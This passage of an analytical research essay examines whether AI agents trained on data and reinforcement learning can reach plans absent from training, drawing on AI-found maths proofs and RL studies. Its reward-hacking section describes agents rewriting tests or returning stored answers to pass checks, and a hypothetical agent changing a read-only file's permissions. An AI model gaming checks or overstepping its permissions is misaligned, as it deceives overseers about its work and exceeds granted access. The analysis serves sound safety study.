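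The argument concerns asking a GPT model for a textbook on AI safety from the year 2100. Its key step is that data collected up to about 2022 have zero probability of containing the real book, so a model that estimates those data more accurately moves away from the real book and towards people's guesses. Millidge allows that a model might at some stage be capable enough to find the solution but not yet accurate enough to suppress it.

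A plan absent from the training data does not necessarily have zero probability under the model. A distribution that matched the data exactly would assign zero probability to every sentence nobody had written yet. Developers judge a predictor by its average −log P on texts kept out of training, and −log 0 is infinite, so one new sentence in those texts would give such a model the worst possible score. A good predictor therefore has to assign some probability to texts absent from its data, and how it distributes that probability depends on what it learned from the texts in the data.

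The softmax also rules out exact zeros, so the real textbook is within the model's support, the set of outputs with more than zero probability. But a book of 150,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.3 per token has a probability of only about 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰. Any other book of that length that the model might write has a similarly small probability, so the relevant quantity is the total probability of all the texts from which an expert could learn the solution.

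Millidge could accept all this and still say that the total probability is tiny. The people who wrote the data did not know the solution, so a perfect prediction of what such people would write should seldom contain it. I think that is essentially right for this prompt, because the most accurate continuation of a page that pretends to come from 2100 is fiction by someone living now.

The reply is much weaker for other prompts, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,051 = 83 × 97". Its writer may have simply picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads "8,051 =" has to find the factors, which is harder, especially for large numbers. Training rewards the model for predicting such lines correctly, whether or not the writer could have factored the number. Similarly, when a page states a theorem and begins a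 proof, an accurate prediction of the rest should be correct, because most published proofs are.

Millidge also grants that people's guesses about the solution "may or may not be correct". If one guess in a million were correct, a million samples would include a correct one with a probability of about 63%, but someone would still have to recognise it. Nobody has a reliable way to do that for a textbook on AI safety. Open problems in mathematics make a good test of P3 because a computer can check a proof, and the solution to a famous open problem is certainly absent from the training data.

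### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

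An agent given a single prompt can still do a great deal of trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. That is far less than swarms of 10,000 agents used in some earlier work, but enough for an agent to try and abandon many approaches. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for each family of results.

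The length of these runs also shows that the probability of one specific text means little. If a run has a million tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, that exact run has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁵⁷. The model solved hundreds of problems through runs like this because an enormous number of different runs end in a correct proof.

Computers and people both did some of the checking. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

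The model probably didn't find most of the 372 results by trying many examples until one worked. That is a natural way to find a counterexample, a single object that disproves a general statement, but only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

OpenAI's earlier releases involved more human selection or left the number of failures unclear. For some of the proofs in *first proof submissions*, people chose the best of a few attempts. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000, and people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without reaching a solution. The October release is more useful here because it reports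 how many problems were tried.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

One October result, on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, has been studied unusually closely. The full Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, requiring only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. But Maksym Radziwiłł, one of the experts in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

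The proof connects existing ideas in ways nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. It relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It is the strongest available example of a new combination of known components, and it counts heavily against P3 in cases where only the combination is missing from training.

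The proof is weaker evidence about what the model does from one prompt. Constantin lists a zero-free region for the zeta function, evidently this result, as one of two results that did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure. A person also edited the write-up to make it easier to read. Finally, the proof stands out from about 4,000 problems. Even if each problem had only a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing a result this important, we would expect about one.

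### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the proof's size as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines.

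Alpöge and Claude worked very differently from an agent that answers one prompt. They exchanged ideas for more than a month, and Alpöge, who had prepared for this problem since student days, chose the direction. The plan was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and apply them to the zeta function. Near the end, Claude did most of the technical work, including parts outside Alpöge's expertise.

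The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. His argument uses a polynomial constructed to have a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating them with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and suggested how long the chain should be.

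*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that, by the next day, the organisations behind Lean had announced that the proof passed their computer checks. Rubinstein recompiled every file, confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 declarations it uses. These checks found no errors. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, which also passed.

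People need longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein, with help from several AI systems, wrote a 265-page guide to explain it in the language of classical number theory. The 22 November version still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove in readable form. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and that the recent AI proofs haven't made this possible. Their complaint is about the value of such proofs, but it also affects P2, because nobody can tell whether an argument contains a new component until someone has understood it.

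The evidence so far is mixed. The use of Stepanov's argument and theta lifts looks like recombination, but some ideas from the simpler setting were new. Yates suggests this may be mathematics' counterpart to move 37.

### Likely in one attempt, or reached after many

These results refute P3 as a general rule about what agents can reach. They don't refute Millidge's narrower claim about a model trained only to predict text, because developers now also train such models by reinforcement learning. They also don't show how likely a model is to propose an unprecedented solution in a single attempt.

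The October success rate of 9.3% (372 of about 4,000 problems) could mean that the model had a 9.3% chance on every problem, or that it was nearly certain to succeed on 9.3% of them and had almost no chance on the rest. Ten more attempts per problem would distinguish the two cases. The model would succeed at least once on about 62% of the problems in the first case, but still only about 9.3% in the second. The second case would fit a version of P3 in which the model finds some solutions easily and almost never finds others.

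The October release shows that an agent can solve an open problem in a single attempt, if an attempt means one prompt. It shows much less if an attempt means the first approach the agent writes down, since millions of tokens leave room for many failed approaches before the one that works.

The Riemann proof is even less like a single sample, because working with a mathematician resembles the step-by-step revision described earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof needs ten key ideas and that a model has a 10% chance of proposing each one. It would propose all ten in a row one time in ten billion. With up to twenty tries at each idea and a mathematician to recognise the good ones, it would succeed about 27% of the time. A proof reached with this help is therefore little evidence about whether the model would ever have produced it in a single sample.

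## How reinforcement learning changes what a model proposes

Developers now train their leading models on the models' own attempts as well as on human text, so a plan absent from the human text can still enter the training data. Suppose every text a model has read describes finding a fault by checking code changes one at a time, but in one attempt out of a thousand the model repeatedly halves the list of changes to find the one responsible. If that attempt succeeds and earns a reward, the model becomes slightly more likely to use the same plan again. After many rounds, the plan is common in both the model's attempts and its training data.

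The patterns in P2 must therefore include any that the model once produced by chance and the reward then reinforced. P3 becomes harder to apply, because a plan's absence from human text is weak evidence of how probable the plan is after reinforcement learning. That probability depends on how rare the plan was beforehand and whether the scoring procedure scored it highly.

### How a reward reshapes the probabilities

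A standard idealisation shows how far a reward can move a plan. Let π₀(y) be the probability of attempt y before reinforcement learning and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

E_π[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

This is the earlier trade-off between a plan's value and its closeness to the learned distribution, except that β now sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. To find the best π, define

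π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all attempts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the quantity to maximise into

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence is smallest. The divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π\*. Each attempt's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), so π\* is called a reward-tilted distribution.

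Now suppose a plan earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If the plan starts with probability w, it ends with

w × exp(1/β) / (w × exp(1/β) + 1 − w)

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same formula, but its β is the inverse of the one here. A few values show how much the result depends on the penalty.

| Starting probability | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
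|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.96 | almost 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000007 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.1, the model nearly always proposes a plan that it used to propose once in a thousand attempts. With β at 0.5, the same plan becomes about seven times as likely but stays rare. A plan with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies the original probability. But the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so under this formula a light enough penalty could make any rewarded plan common.

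### Plans that training never samples

The formula assumes that the algorithm knows the reward of every possible attempt, whereas a real algorithm learns only from the attempts it samples. If it samples 16 attempts at a task, a plan with a probability of 10⁻⁶ is among them with a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁶ ≈ 0.000016

or about 1 in 62,500. In nearly every group, then, the plan earns no reward because it never appears.

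Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what the model learns from a group in which every attempt fails. In GRPO, the widely used method that compares attempts within a group, each attempt gets an advantage, and the algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

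If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625. The success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. The hardest problems are most likely to produce such groups.

Reinforcement learning is more likely to reinforce a general habit than an equally rare solution to one problem, because the habit can appear in attempts at any problem. Zhou's training run included about two million attempts (1,000 updates with 2,048 attempts each), and only a small share of them were at any single problem. A solution to one problem with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per attempt would almost certainly never have appeared, while a habit with the same probability on every problem would have appeared about twice, giving the algorithm a little to reinforce.

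Developers can work around the sampling limit, for example by giving partial credit. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write formal specifications, which state in the Lean language exactly what a program must do. A fully successful answer had to compile, pass a set of tests and satisfy AI judges. For the larger model, 37% of the groups of attempts at writing a specification contained no full success. With a reward of 1 or 0, every attempt in those groups would have scored 0, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues instead gave 0.1 to an answer that failed to compile, 0.2 to one that compiled but failed its tests, and 0.4 to one that only the AI quality judges rejected. With these rewards, 88% of the groups without a full success still contained differences in score that the model could learn from.

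Training on easier problems can also help a model solve harder ones. Suppose a solution needs two independent ideas, and the model proposes each with a probability of 0.001. It will propose both in about one attempt in a million. If the training set includes problems that need only one of the ideas, the model will solve those about once in a thousand attempts, and the rewards might raise the probability of each idea to 0.5. It would then propose both in a quarter of its attempts, even if it had never produced the full solution during training. The small transformer that learned to back out of dead ends learned in similar stages, first on shallow trees and then on deeper ones.

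In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. The arithmetic above assumes that a model that has learned both ideas separately will also use them together. This assumption often fails, as it did for most of the pairs of skills that Sun and colleagues tested. A model may need rewards for combining skills as well as for having them.

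### Whether training adds solutions or sharpens old ones

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities its base model lacks began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their trained versions. The trained models had a higher success rate when given one attempt at each problem. But when both had many attempts, the base models caught up and sometimes solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

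Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success in one attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average success in one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But the base model had a better than 99% chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model can solve only the first, so pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

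Later studies have found effects ranging from a slight loss to a clear gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Cai and colleagues used AIME and an easier set called MATH500, Zhou used olympiad problems, and Wang and colleagues used their specification task. The figures are percentages of problems solved before and after reinforcement learning. Those for Cai and colleagues are averages over five models and three sets of problems.

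| Study | Starting model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 |
| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 10.2 → 25.1 | 69.1 → 68.3 |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary training | Five models | 8.0 → 12.8 | 49.0 → 48.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, curriculum | The same five | 8.0 → 17.5 | 49.0 → 58.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | 18.7 → 65.7 | 85.7 → 96.3 |

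Zhou's overall loss of 0.8 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. But on problems that the base model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of its attempts, pass@256 fell by 39 points. Zhou explains this by the sampling limit. With groups of eight, a solution with a 1% probability is missing from 92% of groups. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and can wipe out the rare solution before it has earned a reward.

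To test this explanation, Zhou repeated the training but held the model close to its original distribution on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 rose to 73.0%, above the base model's 69.1%, and the success rate on a single attempt also rose. The training recipe is therefore at least partly responsible for the shrinking coverage. The size of the loss on rarely solved problems is less certain, because one of Zhou's tables lists about 200 problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, while another lists about 650 in the rarely solved group alone.

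Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning had opposite effects on different starting models. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Their curriculum was more reliable. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts the model needed for each training problem, gave it 20 worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of its ability, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Before the curriculum, models failed a test problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases. Afterwards, they solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 problems they had solved before.

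This doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, since the worked solutions may have made the missing ideas likely enough to sample. The starting scores are also oddly low. In this study, Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, while the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 21% of them in a single attempt in a test by Zhang and colleagues. Something in the test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered the models' scores, and part of the gain may come from learning to work under those conditions.

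Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave a model 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems, both before and after reinforcement learning. It solved 256 of the problems both times, 33 only after training, 1 only before training, and 10 neither time. After training, it solved more problems with eight attempts at each than it had solved with 256 before training.

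Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the starting model on 19,500 examples, so it was not a base model. It was still weak at the task, and they cite a study of prolonged reinforcement learning that also found the largest expansion where the starting model was weak. More attempts would somewhat narrow the gap between the starting model and the trained one. The last three doublings of k, up to 256, added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points to the starting model's score. If each further doubling added two thirds as much as the one before, the score would level off at about 91%, still below the trained model's 96.3%.

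No such test can show that a solution was impossible before training, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt, at 95% confidence. But P3 is about which plans are improbable, and on that question the two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to. If training raises a solution's frequency from one attempt in 100,000 to one in two, it has only sharpened the old distribution, but the agent now proposes in half its attempts a plan it would hardly ever have proposed before. Although reinforcement learning can't add to a model's support, it can add to its practical support, the outputs likely enough to appear in a feasible number of samples. It can also remove some, as Zhou found.

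### A few tokens that redirect a solution

Zhang and colleagues went on to ask which of a trained model's choices account for its better results. In their main experiment, with 16 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the two versions of the model write solutions together:

1. Both models read the problem and the solution so far, and a program notes the most likely next token under each.
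2. If the two tokens are the same, the program samples the next token from the base model.
3. If they differ, the program adds the trained model's token.
4. Both models continue from the longer text.

The trained model generated only about 4% of the text, but the success rate rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

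The solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent still amounted to about 250 borrowed tokens per solution. Each one changed the text from which the base model continued. On its own, the base model wrote solutions about half as long.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with this word and continue on its own, it solved 13.2% of the problems. This single token accounted for 35% of the gain, and the later tokens added another 5.2 points. In one solution, the trained model's next token after the text reached a total of 809 was "Wait", and the solution then checked for double counting.

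Simple rules that insert the word "Wait" lowered the success rate, which suggests that the model had learned more than to say the word. One such rule lowered the rate to 4.5%, and forcing the word after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%. In the successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words. The choice of token mattered as well as its position. When the program used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, again after an "Alright" opening, the success rate was only 14.7%.

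Another test, by Zhang and colleagues, bears directly on the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution. Their method aims to draw each solution in proportion to the fourth power of its probability under the base model, so a solution twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This brought no consistent improvement on AIME, and on MATH-500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The method had trouble with long answers, which ended in repetition more often, so a better version might do more. Still, the reward-tilting formula describes making correct solutions more likely, which is different from favoring solutions that were already likely.

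Reinforcement learning also made the model's solutions more alike. Among 16 solutions to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2, and a mixture of the two 9.7. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%, though the mixture's lead over the base model could be chance. Some of the trained model's choices therefore helped on problems it missed on its own, perhaps because its solutions varied too little. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this proves that training created lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

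*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 interpretability study, tracked features of a model's internal activity during reinforcement learning and found that they shifted slightly and gradually. Steering those features directly recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. According to the study, this suggests that reinforcement learning mainly draws out what the model already had.

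The narrowing also occurs outside mathematics. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models with older chat models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. When the chat models generated text, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Their answers to the same prompt often shared whole phrases in the same order. An agent that writes four drafts with such a model may get less variety than it would with the base model, much as AlphaGo's search worked worse with proposals from the network trained by reinforcement learning.

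The chat models were also worse at predicting human text, even text from conversations with assistants. Millidge's argument about the textbook from 2100 depends on the model getting ever better at predicting human data, but reinforcement learning moves the model away from predicting that data and towards producing whatever scores well.

### Reward hacking

An agent can score well without doing the task. For example, it can make the online shop's test pass by changing the expected total in the test. Exploiting the scoring procedure to earn a reward is called reward hacking, and the tilting formula applies to it as to any other plan.

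Suppose an agent tries this trick once in 1,000 attempts, and the scorer gives it the same reward of 1 as an honest repair. Tilting with β = 0.1 then multiplies the probabilities of both plans by the same factor. On an easy task, where the agent repairs the code honestly in 20% of its attempts, the trick's probability after tilting is only about 0.5%. On a hard task, where an honest repair has a probability of 10⁻⁶, it is about 96%. Reward hacking is therefore most likely to become the model's main behavior on tasks where it rarely finds an honest solution.

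Wang and colleagues documented several kinds of reward hacking while training their specification models in 2026. Some attempts detected the test inputs and returned stored answers instead of solving the problem, or copied the given tests into the program. Automatic checks caught these shortcuts in 0.7% of the larger model's programming attempts (roughly 740) and 1.4% of the smaller model's (roughly 1,580). Other attempts rewrote a test so that it expected a different result. The researchers gave stored or copied answers a reward of 0 and altered tests a reward of 0.1.

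Wang and colleagues recalculated the advantages from the recorded attempts at repairing faulty specifications, and found that a slightly higher reward for attempts that failed the check for altered tests would have had a large effect. With a reward of 0.1, 0.8% of these attempts had a positive advantage, but with a reward of 0.2 the figure would have been 58.3%, because so many of the attempts they were compared with scored even lower. Training would then have made altering tests more common, even though a full solution still earned five times as much.

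The models had not learned from their fine-tuning examples to use these tricks to succeed, because Wang and colleagues kept only examples that met their acceptance criteria. In that sense the models found the behaviour themselves. But programmers have long known that they can store the expected answers, so the pretraining text probably contained this component. The case therefore bears more on P3 than on P2. It shows how a plan that developers never demonstrated, and tried to keep out, can become common if the reward favours it even slightly.

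### Which traits spread

Some researchers now try to predict which behaviours will become common, much as biologists predict which genes will spread through a population. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how strongly the reward favours it. If a share p of attempts show the behaviour and their average advantage is A, then in each batch the logarithm of the behaviour's weight grows by

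c × p × A

where c is a constant of the training recipe. Advantages within a group average out to zero. A behaviour that scores g standard deviations above the alternatives therefore has A = g × (1 − p), and the growth per batch is

c × g × p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 250 times as large as at p = 0.001. If g stays the same, a behaviour that starts out ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many batches to become common, and it may never become common in a training run of limited length. The sampling limit therefore slows the spread of a rare behaviour even when the behaviour appears. According to the report, the behaviours that matter for safety are mostly visible before reinforcement learning, but their frequency can change dramatically during it.

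The advantage also depends on what else the model produces, as happened with the specification models. Correct but slow programs received a reward of 0.5. Early in training, when few attempts produced a correct and fast program, a slow one usually scored above its group's average, and slow programs grew from 14.5% to 67.4% of the larger model's correct programs. As fast programs became common, slow ones fell below the average, and by the end they made up 0.4%. The smaller model found fast programs less often and finished with 30.4% slow ones.

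Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) gives a more general account. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to replace the mostly verbal arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that researchers can test. One prediction is that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

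A rough count shows why variety in training tasks could favor a general strategy over a narrow trick. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts. A trick that works in only one kind of task has a probability of 0.001 per attempt there, while the general strategy of working out what earns a high score has a probability of 0.0001 per attempt everywhere. If every attempt is at that one kind of task, the trick appears about 100 times and the general strategy about 10 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick appears about once and the general strategy still about 10 times. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of the same question, likewise finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out less probable.

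Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and found that later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning learns to seek reward.

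## What happens when the situation is unlike training

According to P4, a plan that is improbable in training stays improbable when people put the agent to use. Training alone can't guarantee this, because it only lowers the model's average error over the contexts in its data. A context is everything the model has read before it writes the next token. If D(c) is the share of training that takes place in context c, the training algorithm minimises

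Σ_c D(c) × loss(c)

A context that never appears in training has a D(c) of zero, so the model's probabilities there could take any values without changing the sum. Very rare contexts barely affect the sum. If a context makes up one billionth of training and the loss there is 10 units too high, the average loss rises by only 10⁻⁸.

Suppose the online shop's agent could edit every file in all its training tasks. It now finds a missing discount call, but the checkout file is read-only because another team maintains it. The agent could ask that team to make the repair, or it could change the file's permissions and edit it. It almost never changed permissions in training because it never had to, so its training record is little help in predicting what it will do now. If the probability that it changes permissions is one in a million in familiar contexts but 0.3 in contexts like this one, and such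 contexts make up 1% of its jobs, it will change permissions in about 0.3% of all jobs, which is 3,000 times the rate that tests in familiar contexts would suggest.

Agents can behave very differently in different contexts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on when agents cheat to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Nobody outside the developers knows whether either context resembled the models' training, but a tester who had seen only agents without cheating neighbours would have badly underestimated how often the others cheated.

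### Why past behaviour might persist

Since the data don't determine what a model does in new contexts, P4 depends on how networks generalise. Millidge gives two reasons to expect amortised agents to stay close to what they did before. First, unlike a planner that searches, a learned function can only generalise from its data. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly can't generalise accurately far from their data, and suspects this is true of function approximation in general. Second, the error of these networks falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power, following curves known as scaling laws. Millidge infers that developers could in theory characterise an agent's behaviour in new situations before deploying it, and that sudden jumps in ability are less likely.

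The first reason is about accuracy, but a network that generalises badly may either repeat an old answer or produce one unlike anything it gave before. One reader objected to the second reason because scaling laws describe error on data similar to the training data. More data and larger models should reduce wrong generalisation elsewhere too, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody can list all the ways a situation might differ. Another reader thought Millidge had mistaken the way today's networks happen to generalise for a property of everything that learns a distribution. Millidge partly anticipates these objections by naming wrong generalisation as the main remaining risk.

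"Previous behaviour" is also ambiguous. Faced with the read-only file, the agent might keep sending the same edit even though the system rejects it each time. It would then be falling back on a familiar but unsuitable plan, as Millidge's claim predicts. It might instead lose track of the task and call tools that don't exist, which would be an incoherent error. Or it might change the permissions, add the missing call and report that the test now passes. In that case it would be competently pursuing something its developer didn't intend, and whether it had departed from its previous behaviour would depend on whether one compares its actions or its goal.

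### Familiar steps applied to new problems

Researchers can study the first two outcomes most cleanly in models whose whole training they control. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations that change them. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The other moves the first letter to the end. The model had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result as its chain of thought.

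The models were then tested on problems increasingly different from the training data. The edit distance in the table measures how many changes are needed to correct the output, and 0 is a perfect match.

| Test problems | Fully correct | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 0 |
| A new pair made of two practised operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| A pair with one operation missing from training | 0% | 0.17 |
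| A pair made only of an operation missing from training | 0% | 0.30 |

The details of the errors are more informative than the totals. Zhao and colleagues found that models that had practised every pair of operations except replacing letters twice always got the intermediate reasoning right on that pair but almost never the answer. The models fell back on the most similar pair they knew, which was replacing the letters and then moving them. For example, replacing the letters of LAMB gives YNZO, and replacing them again should restore LAMB, but moving them instead would give NZOY.

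The opposite happened when models had practised replacing letters and then moving them, but were tested on moving and then replacing. Every answer was correct even though every chain of thought was wrong. The models had followed the practised order, which happens to give the same result. For LAMB, moving first gives AMBL and replacing first gives YNZO, but both orders end at NZOY. A developer who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models had coped with the new problem.

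Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to keep their reasoning the same length as in training. Models trained only on one-step problems failed on two-step ones, and vice versa. Changes in format also hurt performance. Inserting a stray token into the question did more harm than deleting or replacing one, and changing the letters or the named operations did more harm than changing the surrounding words.

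These results support the idea that models fall back on past behaviour, and the growing edit distances suggest that output gets less orderly as problems get less familiar. In the most extreme case, two off-the-shelf models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gave random answers to the letter problems before Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them on such problems. After fine-tuning, both showed the same pattern of success and failure as the small models.

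Lee and colleagues' 152-million-parameter model did much better on the same kind of test. It solved all 200 arithmetic problems that put practised operations in an order its training lacked, while the letter models solved almost none of theirs. The letter models had seen at most a few pairs of operations and no other text, so their training did little to make them treat each operation as a separate part. Lee's model had read web text and several kinds of arithmetic, including worked examples. Models therefore seem to hold less rigidly to old patterns when their training is more varied, and the training of commercial models is enormously varied. The letter models also learned the missing pair quickly in further training, when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data.

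Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much performance can suffer. With plenty of training examples, it comes to roughly

error in use ≤ error in training + 2BΔ

B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of problems in training and in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of problems. With B at 1, a training error of 0.02 and a Δ of 0.1, the error in use is at most 0.22. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out, because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. The limit also covers only how often an agent goes wrong, so a model that repeats an old plan and one that pursues a harmful new plan can both satisfy it.

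### Planning puzzles with disguised names

Researchers who can't control a model's training can still disguise a familiar problem. In Blocksworld, they can replace words such as "pick up" and "stack" with unrelated ones and leave the rules unchanged. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules, but a model that relies on training text about blocks should do worse.

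Early models did far worse on planning problems when the usual names were disguised. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of Blocksworld problems with the usual names, while none reached 5% with disguised names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 97.8% with the usual names and 52.8% with disguised ones.

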